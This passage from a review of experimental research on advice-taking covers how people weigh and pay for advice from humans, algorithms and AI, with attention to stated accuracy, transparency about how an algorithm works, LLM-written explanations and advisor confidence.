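Even players with official ratings had to guess at the numbers in the payoff rule. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) gave people both numbers. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, judged its direction, and said how confident they were. The researchers built seven artificial advisers from each person's own results. One was more accurate than the participant, one was less accurate, others differed in how confident they were or how well their confidence tracked their accuracy,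 and one matched the participant in all these respects.

Two experiments had 89 participants in total. In the first, participants learned about each adviser only from the right answers they saw after every trial. In the second, they also read descriptions of the adviser's performance and their own. Participants adjusted to the different advisers and became more accurate with advice, but fell well short of what a statistical model could achieve with the same information. They gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence even with both descriptions, and they lost the most accuracy with the best advisers.

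Zonca and colleagues also found that people had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser in general to a particular answer. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to accepting that an expert usually knows better but deciding a little too often that the current case is an exception. The same habit would explain why students who rated the stock algorithm above themselves still kept their own forecast more than half the time, and why people tried to beat a 70% rule.

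Zonca and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to faulty processing of the information. They found that the losses varied with how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, which suggests that beliefs about one's own accuracy are at least part of the cause. If so, telling people their average accuracy is not enough to fix the problem, because they become overconfident again with each new question. A preference for control could also produce some of the same behaviour, since people who like their own answers will give them too much weight.

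### The same figure for a person and an algorithm

These findings don't establish whether a stated accuracy figure has a different effect when the advisor is a machine. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 American online workers to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Participants looked at photographs and the prices of comparable houses, gave an estimate, saw an advisor's lower estimate, and revised their own. The advisor was either an estate agent called Val Jones or an algorithm called eValEstate. Half the participants read that 90% of the advisor's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price, and the others received no accuracy figure.

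The researchers also varied the purpose of the valuation. Some participants were deciding whether to sell the house, and others were reporting its value on a business loan application, where they could expect someone to check the figure.

For the decision to sell, the 90% figure raised the shift rate for both kinds of advisor, from 0.53 to 0.65 for the algorithm. For the loan application, the figure raised the estate agent's shift rate from 0.58 to 0.79 but barely changed the algorithm's (0.72 without it and 0.70 with it).

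Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of valuations that are wrong, and forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Their pilot study makes this doubtful, because it found no difference in how much people used the advice when its stated accuracy was 90% and when it was 99%. If the 10% error rate had been discouraging people, reducing it to 1% should have made them use the advice more.

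A simpler explanation is that people filling in a loan application already thought well of the algorithm. Without any accuracy figure, they moved 0.72 of the way to its estimate, compared with 0.58 for the estate agent's, so the 90% figure may only have confirmed what they believed. In a follow-up with 101 people, 54% of those who had to give an "objective" valuation chose the algorithm as their advisor, compared with 37% of those who had to give an "accurate" one. People may therefore have wanted the algorithm for a loan application because it looked unbiased, and cared less about its accuracy. The researchers consider the possibility that trust in the algorithm was already too high to rise much, but think it less likely, because on the loan application the 90% figure made the estate agent's advice seem more credible but not the algorithm's.

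The evidence for any difference is thin. The key statistical test gives a p-value of 0.02, but it is one-tailed, and the usual two-tailed version would be just under 0.05. Participants earned a flat dollar regardless of how accurate their valuation was. The advisor's estimate was always 6% below the participant's own, so someone who greatly overvalued the house received a greatly inflated estimate from an advisor described as 90% accurate. The experiment can therefore show how persuasive the stated accuracy was, but not whether people used the advice too much or too little.

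Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, found no such exception when they compared advice from human experts, algorithms and systems that combine the two. Stating the accuracy increased use of all three, and people used more accurate sources more, whatever their type. Participants had expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more than that of the other two. Within each type of advisor, though, people who thought it more accurate used its advice more.

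## Paying for advice

When advice is free, people have little reason not to look at it, even if they think it's poor. When they have to pay, they must decide how much better they expect to do with it. If they judge advisors well, they should offer more for accurate ones and nothing for those that can't improve their answers.

### Signals of known accuracy

Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, tested this with abstract signals. Participants put a price on seeing a signal before guessing which of two states was true. They had no subject knowledge to draw on and no expert or machine to like or dislike.

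Suppose the two states are equally likely and a right guess pays $10. Without a signal, a participant expects to earn $5. A signal that is right 60% of the time raises this to $6, so it is worth $1. By the same calculation, a 75% signal is worth $2.50 and a 90% signal is worth $4.

Ambuehl and Li found that people's valuations of signals rose too slowly with accuracy, so people undervalued the best signals. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, say the same experiment also showed that people overvalue poor signals, and cite later work that found a similar pattern in sports betting and financial markets. Someone with this bias might offer $1.50 for the 60% signal and only $1.50 more for the 90% one, even though the better signal is worth $3 more to her.

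Ambuehl and Li attribute the bias mainly to how people update their beliefs. After seeing the 90% signal, a participant should be 90% sure of the answer, but someone who underreacts might be only 80% sure. She will still follow the signal, so her mistake doesn't reduce her earnings if the signal is free. But if the signal costs $3.50, she will turn it down even though it is worth $4. The bias could therefore go undetected in an experiment with free advice.

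Participants also disproportionately preferred signals that might give them certainty. Suppose one signal is right 75% of the time, whether the truth is A or B. Another always shows "A" when the truth is A, and shows "A" or "B" with equal probability when the truth is B. Following the second signal also gives the right answer 75% of the time, so both are worth $2.50. But only the second can make a participant certain, because it never shows "B" when the truth is A.

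How strongly people reacted to signals was fairly consistent across types of choice and was unrelated to measures of mathematical aptitude. This suggests that the bias is not simply due to errors in calculation.

Other experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether people buy too much information or too little. In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), an experiment on school applications, participants on average bid less for information than it was worth in theory. The paper also cites evidence that people buy too much information when it is expensive and too little when it is cheap. We should expect both errors if people's valuations barely respond to what the information is worth, because they will then overpay for nearly worthless advice and pass up bargains.

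### Bids for share-price forecasts

The 311 Osaka students in Hanaki and colleagues' first experiment did not know how accurate their advisor was. They forecast ten share prices, much as in Tse and colleagues' experiment, then made a single bid of 0 to 10 points that applied to the advice on all ten. A computer drew a separate price for the advice on each graph, so a student might buy it for only some graphs. Students then forecast all ten share prices again. They could earn up to 20 points per forecast and received another 10 points per graph, which they could spend on advice or keep.

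The researchers offered each student only one source of advice: a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, or the average forecast of 233 students from the same university. The results for the first ten graphs were:

| | Algorithm | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bid (points) | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
| Share who bid nothing | 6% | 8% | 20% |
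| Mean shift rate after buying | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Buyers' gain in forecast points | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Buyers' gain after paying | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |
| Break-even bid | 0 | 1.94 | 1.11 |

Students bid the most for the least accurate advice. Those who bought the algorithm's forecasts improved by only 0.07 points per graph. Students in the same group improved by 0.50 points on graphs where they got no advice, just from looking again.

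Based on earlier work on algorithm aversion, Hanaki and colleagues had predicted that the experts would attract the highest bids. The algorithm attracted higher bids than the experts, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.095). Students clearly bid more for either than for their peers' forecasts. They may have judged the peer advice by what one student knows about shares, but averaging 233 forecasts cancels out many individual errors and can give a much better forecast than a typical student's.

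The break-even bid is the highest bid at which buyers would not have lost money on average. This standard is lenient because buyers pay the drawn price, which averages about half their bid. Someone who gains 1 point from advice can therefore bid about 2 before she loses money overall, though she would earn the most by bidding 1. The experts' figures fit this arithmetic well, but the students' figures don't, perhaps because the low bidders among them gained less from the advice than the high bidders did.

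### Why the forecasts were worth so little

Many economists would have bid nothing for the advice. According to the efficient market hypothesis, share prices already reflect all available information, so an advisor has nothing to predict with. Advice could still help a student whose own forecasts were far off by making them more sensible, but the student could get much of this benefit for free by using the last price on the graph as a forecast. In one screenshot from Hanaki and colleagues' second experiment, the last price is 95.962, the algorithm's forecast is 97.026 and the experts' is 96.434, so both forecasts are within about 1% of the last price.

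The mistakes also cost little. Only one of the four sets of forecasts counted for payment, at 6 yen a point, so losing 3.08 points on a graph reduced a buyer's expected earnings by less than 5 yen. Some students may have been happy to pay that much out of curiosity to see the algorithm's forecasts. That would not be a mistake, but it doesn't explain why they were so much more curious about the algorithm than about their peers.

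### High bidders did not follow more closely

For all three sources, students who bid more for advice did not move further towards it once they had it. One reason may be that buyers of the algorithm's and experts' forecasts already moved about 80% of the way to the advice, which left little room for the highest bidders to move further. Each bid also covered ten graphs, so it could not reflect a student's doubts about any one of them.

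An average shift of 0.8 is large compared with the roughly 0.5 that Tse and colleagues found for their good algorithm, whose advice was free. As in the lie-detection experiment, buyers may have valued the advice more to begin with, or paying for it may have made them more willing to follow it. Here, the random prices make it possible to test the second explanation. Among students who made the same bid, chance determined who paid 1 point and who paid 4, so if paying makes people follow advice, those who paid 4 should have followed it more.

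After the first ten graphs, students saw how many points each forecast had earned and bid again for advice on ten new graphs. They again bid the most for the algorithm's advice and the least for advice from students, and buyers again lost money. Students who had bought more advice the first time cut their bids more. This may not show learning, because they had also bid the most, and unusually high bids tend to fall the next time even if nobody has learned anything.

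### A second experiment with fuller feedback

Hanaki and colleagues considered three explanations for the overpayment. The detailed descriptions of the algorithm and the analysts may have made both sound too impressive. The feedback may have been too sparse to show students what the advice was worth. Students who bid little rarely saw the advice, so they had little chance to learn about it.

A second experiment, run in February 2026 with 201 students, tested these explanations. Half could buy advice from the algorithm and half from the experts. Within each half, some students read the original description and others read only that the forecasts came from an algorithm or from human experts. Students now made a new bid for each of 20 graphs. After each graph they saw the actual price, the advice (whether or not they had bought it), how many points the advice would have earned, and how much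 they had gained or lost after paying for it. They moved sliders on a screen to earn the 10 points they could spend on advice, because people in the first experiment might have been careless with money they had been given.

The descriptions made no detectable difference to the first bid or to the average over all 20. In an analysis that also accounted for students' experience during the experiment, bids for the algorithm were slightly lower when it was described, though this could be chance. Yet the description contained a good reason to bid more. It said the algorithm had learned from share prices up to January 2020, and the instructions said all the graphs began before July 2018, so the algorithm might have trained on some of the prices it was forecasting. Either few students noticed this, or they did not think it mattered.

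First bids for the described algorithm were 3.03, compared with 4.97 in the earlier experiment, and those for the described experts were 3.75, compared with 4.21. Students no longer bid more for the algorithm than for the experts. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that students bid less because they were more careful with points they had earned and less curious about advice they would see anyway. The two experiments differed in several other ways and took place about two years apart, so it is hard to know which change mattered. Students who bought the algorithm's forecasts moved about 0.6 of the way towards them, less than buyers of the experts' forecasts did (0.71 without a description and 0.77 with one).

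This time, students who bid more for the algorithm's advice did follow it more closely. Each extra point on the bid was associated with a shift rate 0.03 to 0.06 higher, depending on the analysis. There was no such link for the experts. The new timing might explain part of the change, because students now bid right after making a forecast and rating their confidence in it. A high bid could therefore mean that a student was unsure about that graph. Students did bid less when they were more confident in their own forecast, as expected under the payoff rule.

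### Why feedback did not end the overpayment

Students' bids fell by only about 0.04 points a round for the algorithm and 0.03 for the experts, which adds up to less than one point over the 20 rounds.

Students bid more for the algorithm's advice when it had improved their earlier forecasts by more. Their bids did not respond to whether the improvement had been worth the price, although the feedback screen showed this, so they also seem to have learned from the wrong figure. A student who pays 4 points for advice that improves her forecast by 1 point has lost 3 points, but the purchase looks like a success if she looks only at her forecast.

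Meanwhile, the advice became less useful. Students' unaided forecasts earned an average of about 12.5 points in the first ten rounds and 14.5 in the last ten. The later graphs may have been slightly easier, although the researchers had spread different price patterns evenly across the rounds. In the first ten rounds, advice from both the experts and the algorithm improved buyers' forecasts, and the experts' advice helped more. In the last ten, both helped less, and the algorithm's effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Students lowered their bids, but the value of the advice fell faster, so their losses from buying it grew.

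Hanaki and colleagues recommend that regulators require advisors to disclose their performance. The second experiment makes it doubtful that this would be enough, since the students saw the advisor's error, their own error and the net result of each purchase up to 20 times. However, they saw these figures for one graph at a time, and share prices are noisy. A summary such as "this advice improves the average student's forecast by half a point" would be easier to use when deciding how much to bid, but neither experiment tested one.

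### Robots that were either perfect or useless

In the experiment by Bregolin and colleagues, which had 307 participants in Toulouse, the advisors were simple computer programs shown on screen as drawings of robots. Participants knew that each robot was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). A new robot therefore had a 75% chance of being right.

Participants guessed the colour of a ball that the computer drew from a jar of ten. The jar held either six or seven green balls, and the rest were blue. In each of 15 rounds, a participant guessed the colour of one ball with free advice and then of a second ball, for which she could buy advice from the same robot. A right guess earned 500 points (5 euros). In the first ten rounds, advice on the second ball cost 5 points, or 1% of the prize.

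Participants did not learn whether the robot had been right about the first ball until the round was over, but its answer was still a clue. Most of the balls were green, so a perfect robot would say "green" more often than "blue", while a defective one would say each equally often. A robot that said "green" was therefore more likely to be perfect. The advice on the second ball was worth 500 points multiplied by the difference between the robot's expected accuracy and the chance of being right by just guessing green:

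| Green balls in jar | Robot's first answer | Chance it is perfect | Expected accuracy | Value of its next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Green | 55% | 77% | 86 points |
| 6 | Blue | 44% | 72% | 61 points |
| 7 | Green | 58% | 79% | 46 points |
| 7 | Blue | 38% | 69% | 0 points |

With six green balls, everyone should have bought the advice every time, but with seven, they should have bought it only from robots that had said "green".

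In the main sessions, participants with one robot bought advice 55% of the time when there were six green balls and 49% of the time when there were seven. The robot's first answer made no detectable difference in either case. Participants with seven green balls thus bought advice about as often when it was worthless as when it was worth nine times its price. Those with six green balls rejected advice nearly half the time, although it cost 5 points and was worth at least 61.

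In some later sessions, after the robot's first answer, the researchers asked participants how likely their robot was to be perfect. About half gave the same figure whether the robot had said "green" or "blue". With seven green balls, the average estimate was 4.8 percentage points higher after "green" than after "blue", but it should have been about 21 points higher. With six, the difference was not significant. Participants earned nothing for accurate estimates, so some may not have tried very hard. Participants who thought their robot was more likely to be perfect were no more likely to buy its advice, so poor updating cannot fully explain how people bought advice.

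Participants in these sessions bought advice about 8 percentage points less often than those in the main sessions. Bregolin and colleagues suggest that the question reminded people that the robot might be defective. But they ran these sessions at a different time with different people, which could also explain the gap.

### All the advice or none

Between 22% and 34% of participants, depending on the treatment, either bought all the advice available in every round or never bought any. Among people with one robot and six green balls, 21% always bought and 13% never bought. Always buying was the best policy for this group, but it is impossible to tell whether the 21% had worked this out or just liked having advice.

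Some participants could buy advice from two robots, and they tended to buy from both or neither. Few bought from only one, even when the robots had disagreed about the first ball and buying from one was the sensible choice. The researchers had programmed the robots so that they could disagree only if one was perfect and the other defective. The robot that had said "green" was more likely to be the perfect one, and once a participant had its next answer, the other robot's answer had no additional value.

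Participants who bought advice in some rounds but not others tended to repeat their last buying decision after a correct guess. After a wrong guess, they were about as likely to change it as to repeat it. Relying on the last result could not help them, because every round had new robots.

In the last five rounds, participants first said whether they wanted advice on the second ball, and those who wanted it then bid for it. Their average bid was far above 5 points, although about half of all participants had refused to pay 5 points in the earlier rounds. People seem to have decided whether they were the kind of person who buys advice, and only then thought about the price. In a final questionnaire, most explained their purchases with reasons the researchers classify as cognitive, such as wanting to know, rather than with a wish to earn more.

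Participants did use the advice sensibly once they had it. They usually followed it, and they followed advice of "green" more often than advice of "blue", especially when the jar held more green balls. They seem to have considered what the advice implied about the ball but hardly what it implied about the robot.

### Choosing between two recommendation algorithms

People may find it easier to compare two algorithms they have used than to price one on its own. Schleef (2026) tested this in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* with 284 Americans recruited online. In each round, participants chose one lottery from a list of ten. The lotteries paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities, all of which participants could see.

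Schleef first measured each participant's attitude to risk, and two algorithms then used this measure to select and rank lotteries for that person. One put the lotteries the participant should like best at the top. The other, modelled on an online shop with its own interests, favoured lotteries that the participant would like but that paid out little on average. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds. They knew that the two were different, but saw them labelled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" and had to work out which was better.

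Participants adapted to the worse algorithm by looking further down its lists. They chose its top lottery 21% of the time, compared with 45% for the better algorithm. The lotteries they chose from its lists still paid $0.70 less on average.

Participants then received $1, which they could keep or use to influence which algorithm they would get for ten more rounds. If they spent nothing, they had a 50% chance of getting each algorithm. Each extra percentage point cost 2 cents, so spending the full dollar guaranteed the algorithm they wanted. Only one of the ten rounds could count towards the bonus. For the average participant, raising the chance from 50% to 100% was worth half of $0.70, or 35 cents, but cost $1. Schleef calculated that the gain from the better algorithm was too small to justify paying anything, whatever a participant's attitude to risk.

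Participants paid an average of 14 cents towards getting the better algorithm, counting payments towards the worse one as negative. This raised their chance of getting the better algorithm by 7 percentage points, which was worth about 5 cents. Participants could tell the algorithms apart to some extent, or the average would have been close to zero. But the amount they paid was only weakly related to what they stood to gain. Together, their gains from the better algorithm, any time it saved them and the order in which they had used the two algorithms explained only about 3% of the variation in payments.

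Participants took about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm, so the better one didn't save them time. Saving time would have been a good reason to pay, since a reliable ranking should let people stop reading after the first few lotteries. The better lists might still have felt less tiring to use, and Schleef thinks people were paying for some general impression of this kind.

### Does knowing the accuracy bring prices closer to value?

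At first sight, these experiments suggest that people pay too little for advice when they know how good it is and too much when they have to guess. Ambuehl and Li's participants undervalued accurate signals, and many of Bregolin and colleagues' participants refused very cheap advice from robots whose accuracy they knew. The students in Hanaki and colleagues' experiment and the participants in Schleef's had no accuracy figure and overpaid.

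But the advice was also worth much less in the experiments where people overpaid. If the amount people offer barely depends on what the advice is worth, they will overpay for poor advice and underpay for good advice, whether or not they know its accuracy. Two results favour this explanation. Participants with seven green balls knew the odds and still bought worthless advice. Most of the judges in von Schenk and colleagues' lie-detection study, who had no accuracy figure, declined to pay 5p for a prediction worth about 10p on average.

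Neither result is conclusive. Many participants failed to update the stated odds, which was the only way to recognise the worthless robots, and the lie-detection judges may have been reluctant to accuse anyone. The amounts people paid are also hard to compare across the experiments. The students bid for forecasts they could combine with their own, the judges faced a fixed price, and Schleef's participants chose according to taste, where there was no right answer.

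For a direct test, researchers could sell the same advice to two groups and tell only one of them how accurate it was. Hanaki and colleagues could do this by telling half their students the algorithm's average error before they bid. Those students would also need to know their own average error, because a stated error made little difference to Tse and colleagues' students until they had seen how far off their own forecasts were.

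## Disclosing how an algorithm works, how sure it is, or who is behind it

"Transparency" can mean disclosing how an advisor works, what inputs it uses, how confident it is in each answer or what interests its owner has, and each affects a different part of the decision. Explaining how the advisor works may change how accurate a participant expects it to be overall. A list of inputs lets her check whether she has information the algorithm doesn't use, and a confidence score may help her decide which answers to accept.

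### The same forecasts from an average and a neural network

*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) began with a tool the researchers had built to advise an equipment manufacturer's planners on spare parts. The company wanted to show planners how the tool worked because it expected them to follow its advice more. In a survey of 450 students, about 94% said they would like algorithmic advice on managerial tasks, and about as many wanted to know how the algorithm worked. Students in the same class then chose which spare parts to stock, with advice from a simple algorithm that was always optimal. Those who had read how the algorithm worked followed its advice less often.

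In the main experiment, 509 online workers forecast demand for ten products. For each product, they saw a chart of demand in the last ten periods, forecast demand in the next, saw an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. A perfect forecast earned 10 cents, and the payment fell in proportion to the error.

All participants saw the same ten forecasts from the algorithm. One group knew only that an algorithm had produced them. Another read that the algorithm averaged demand over the last ten periods. The third read that it was a neural network and saw the calculations needed to reproduce a forecast. Both descriptions were accurate because the researchers had trained a network on 100,000 similar demand histories, and for these ten products it gave the same forecasts as the average. One group without an explanation was enough, since participants can't tell a simple algorithm from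 a complex one if its workings are hidden.

| What participants knew | Shift rate | Ignored the advice | Adopted it fully | Final error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm made the forecast | 0.49 | 23% | 19% | 111 |
| It was an average | 0.36 | 42% | 17% | 135 |
| It was a neural network | 0.56 | 20% | 28% | 107 |

The error is the distance between the final forecast and the product's true average demand. The algorithm's own error was 66. Demand fluctuated randomly around a constant level, so no forecast could beat the average of past demand, and participants had no other information. They should have adopted the advice every time.

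Revealing that the advice came from a simple average nearly doubled the share of forecasts on which people ignored it, and raised their final error by 21%. Revealing that it came from a neural network increased use, but the small improvement in accuracy could be due to chance. Participants' understanding of the algorithm did not explain how much they used it. The group told about the average used the advice least, even though they rated their understanding highest, at 6.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.6 for the network and 3.7 with no explanation.

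### Why a simple rule can disappoint

Lehmann and colleagues think that people expect an algorithm to do something fairly complicated and are disappointed to learn that it takes an average. They cite a survey by Logg and colleagues in which 42% of respondents thought of an algorithm as a set of mathematical equations and only 14% as a single formula or piece of logic.

Participants who had read an explanation rated whether the algorithm was too simple or too complex for the task. Each point towards "too simple" went with a shift rate about 0.15 lower, while people who found the algorithm too complex used it as much as those who found it about right. Once these ratings were accounted for, which of the two explanations participants had read no longer mattered. However, participants gave the ratings after their final forecasts, so some may have justified ignoring the algorithm by calling it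 too simple.

A second experiment provides better evidence. Participants now read at the start that demand fluctuated randomly around a constant level, so an average was an obviously sensible forecast. The researchers also replaced the neural network with a regression that checked for a trend. This time, shift rates were similar in all three groups.

This suggests that the simplicity of the arithmetic was not the only reason people in the first experiment distrusted the algorithm. Nobody had told them that the charts contained no trends, so anyone who thought they saw a rising one had reason to distrust a rule that ignored trends. Learning how the algorithm worked therefore made them think it was less accurate, when it should have done the opposite. An accuracy figure might have corrected the mistake, but no group received one.

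In the 2021 version of the paper, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues had only the first experiment and concluded that the effect of transparency depended on how complex the algorithm was. The second experiment led them to conclude in the published version that the effect depends on whether people think the algorithm is complex enough for the task.

A preference for complexity helps people when the complex algorithm is good, as it was here, but could harm them when it is bad. Chevrier, describing research with Corgnet, Guerci and Rosaz, reports that the more complex people think an algorithm is, the more willing they are to follow its wrong advice.

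The amount of detail disclosed may also matter. Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, asked people to weigh a product manager's sales forecast against one from a data scientist's algorithm. In the experiment that compared three levels of detail about the algorithm, more detail increased people's reliance on it up to a point. Participants were dividing their trust between two advisors, so this does not show whether the extra detail would have made them give up a forecast of their own.

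### Knowing what the algorithm leaves out

Lehmann's participants had the same ten figures as the algorithm, so they never had a good reason to depart from its advice. Professional forecasters often have information that an algorithm lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tests how well people use such information. The researchers expected people to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's forecast about the same weight whether or not they knew anything useful about the product. They call this naïve advice weighting.

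Suppose an algorithm forecasts demand of 100 for each of two products. A forecaster knows that a school is about to order 40 extra units of the first product, which isn't in the algorithm's data. She has no special knowledge of the second. Her own forecasts are 140 and 80, and demand will turn out to be 140 and 100. If she always averages her forecast with the algorithm's, she will submit 120 and 90, and miss by 20 and 10. If she keeps her own forecast for the first product and adopts the algorithm's for the second, both will be right.

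Her average shift rate is 0.5 in both cases, so her decisions can become much better without any change in her average use of the algorithm.

In an online experiment with 20 products, participants tended to average in this way, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, reduced their error by 25%. The list of inputs helps because people need to know whether the algorithm has already accounted for their information. If the school's order is already in the algorithm's data, adding 40 units counts the order twice.

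In a third experiment, an intervention that discouraged averaging reduced the error by 34%. It encouraged people to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's forecast. The forecaster in the example would start from 100, add 40 for the school, and leave the forecast for the second product unchanged.

Lehmann's participants also learned the algorithm's inputs when they read that it averaged the last ten periods. But they had no private information to add, so the only sensible response was to keep following the algorithm. A list of inputs helps people who know something that isn't on it, but it might just encourage others to second-guess the algorithm.

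*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports similar evidence from a field experiment on lending. Loan evaluators who saw the main signals behind an algorithm's recommendation did not disagree with it substantially more often, but they chose better cases to overrule. The researchers suggest that the signals helped evaluators notice when the algorithm's reasons were inconsistent.

### Explanations written by language models

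Language models can now write a fluent explanation for each answer. This could help people spot wrong answers, if wrong answers come with worse explanations, but it could also make wrong answers more convincing.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern, and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then either a written explanation or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time.

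Participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation, so the explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Telling participants the AI's accuracy doesn't seem to have helped much either. If the AI was right on 76% of these puzzles, participants could have gained 39 percentage points by following it every time, but they gained only 13. In the lie-detection experiment, too, people who knew the best advisor's accuracy mostly kept their own answers. But Cohen and colleagues gave every participant the 76% figure, so participants might have used the AI even less without it.

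In a second study, 100 people did similar puzzles, some of them with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. The differences among those four groups could all be due to chance, so again there was no sign that adding explanations worked better than giving the answer alone. People who read a language model's explanation accepted 84% of the AI's right answers, but when the AI was wrong, they found the correct solution only 16% of the time.

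Explanations helped a lot in a third study, in which 80 participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also read a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI alone. The group that read these explanations accepted 89% of the AI's right answers and corrected 48% of its wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% for the group that saw only the answers. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, raising accuracy to 55.5%.

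The type of task may account for the difference. An explanation of a logic question is an argument in words, so a reader can follow the steps and see where one fails. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to keep comparing the words with the shapes. But each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy as for the correction of wrong answers, so at least one of them is probably a mistake. The improvement in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but it needs a bigger study.

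### More agreement with the AI when it was wrong

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 320 people. Participants read a short profile and predicted either whether the person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model whose predictions were right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

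The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People agreed with the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The persuasive explanations may have had a similar but slightly weaker effect, and the extremely persuasive ones had even less, perhaps because people found them hard to believe.

Marusich and colleagues also found that, with only a prediction, participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. With an explanation, they followed wrong predictions more often than without one, and this accounted for much of the overall increase in agreement. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

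People can agree more often with wrong predictions and still make better decisions overall, if they also agree more often with right ones. In a task with two possible answers, following a right prediction instead of rejecting it adds one correct answer, and following a wrong one removes one. If the AI is right 70% of the time and explanations raise agreement by 5 percentage points on both kinds of prediction, people gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones. The net gain of 2 points would be hard to detect with 80 people per type of explanation. For accuracy to stay the same, agreement would have to rise more than twice as much on wrong predictions as on right ones.

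Most participants would not have lost anything by following the AI every time. In every group, more than two-thirds did no better than the AI on the cases they saw. For these people, the explanations pushed in a useful direction, but for a poor reason. An explanation that makes people agree more with whatever the AI says would also make them follow an advisor that was worse than they were. (Participants received a flat $5, so they also had no financial reason to examine the explanations closely.)

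### Selling lemonade with 90 percent certainty

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) compared several short explanations in a game that lasted 14 imaginary days. Each of 449 players ran a lemonade stand and decided every morning how many cups to make, from one to ten. They knew the price of lemons and saw a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time. Unsold lemonade went to waste.

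From the third day, players saw an advisor's recommendation after making their own decision and could switch to it. Everyone received advice of the same quality, with one of five labels:

- a human expert's recommendation;
- an algorithm's recommendation, with no explanation;
- an algorithm's recommendation "based on data from lemonade stands over several years";
- the same, with the player's own past sales and market demand added to the list of data;
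- the data from lemonade stands, plus the words "with 90 percent certainty".

On the first day of advice, 73% of players who saw the 90% figure followed the recommendation, compared with an average of 57% for the other explanations. Naming the data the algorithm used made no detectable difference. The advice was perfect for the next few days, and players in all the groups began following it more. By the seventh day, 86% of players were following it. The share had risen less in the group that saw the 90% figure than in the group with no explanation, partly because it had started higher.

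On the seventh day the advisor recommended ten cups for a sunny day, but it rained and nobody bought any. The next day, the share of players who took the advice fell by 41%, to 54%, among those given no explanation. It fell by 21% among those who had seen the 90% figure and by 16% among those who had seen the longer list of data.

The 90% figure may have helped because it prepared players for an occasional failure. Someone who expects one recommendation in ten to be wrong has little reason to abandon the advisor after one mistake in five days. But the longer list of data helped at least as much without any mention of accuracy, so expectations about errors can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for both effects is fairly weak, because the p-values are just under 0.05 and the researchers compared several labels on several days. One or two differences of this size could easily appear by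 chance.

The phrase "with 90 percent certainty" is also ambiguous. Ben David and colleagues treat it as a statement of the model's accuracy, and the model's overall record was consistent with 90%. But the phrase appeared next to each recommendation, so players could have read it as the algorithm's confidence in that day's number. On that reading, the stated confidence was the same on the day the algorithm failed as on the days it was perfect.

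At the end of the game, the researchers asked players how much they would pay to keep the advice. Players with no explanation of the algorithm offered 1.0 game coins (2 cents) on average, and those with any of the three explanations offered 1.8. Perfect advice would add a little under one coin a day to the earnings of someone who already made the best use of the weather forecast. If players were thinking of a single day, the explanations therefore raised their offers from roughly the right price to about twice that. Even the vague reference to several years of data had this effect, although it hadn't persuaded anyone to take the advice on the first day.

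### Confidence that varies from answer to answer

If an advisor always reports 90% confidence, that figure can't help anyone decide which recommendations to reject. To be useful for this, the advisor's confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Chevrier and Massoni (2026), in *When Does Advisor Confidence Improve Decisions?*, call this property discrimination and distinguish it from calibration, which means that average confidence matches average accuracy.

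An advisor can have good calibration without good discrimination, or good discrimination without good calibration. Suppose two advisors each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives 60% confidence for every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The second gives 95% confidence when it is right and 75% when it is wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, but it is very overconfident, since its confidence averages 87%.

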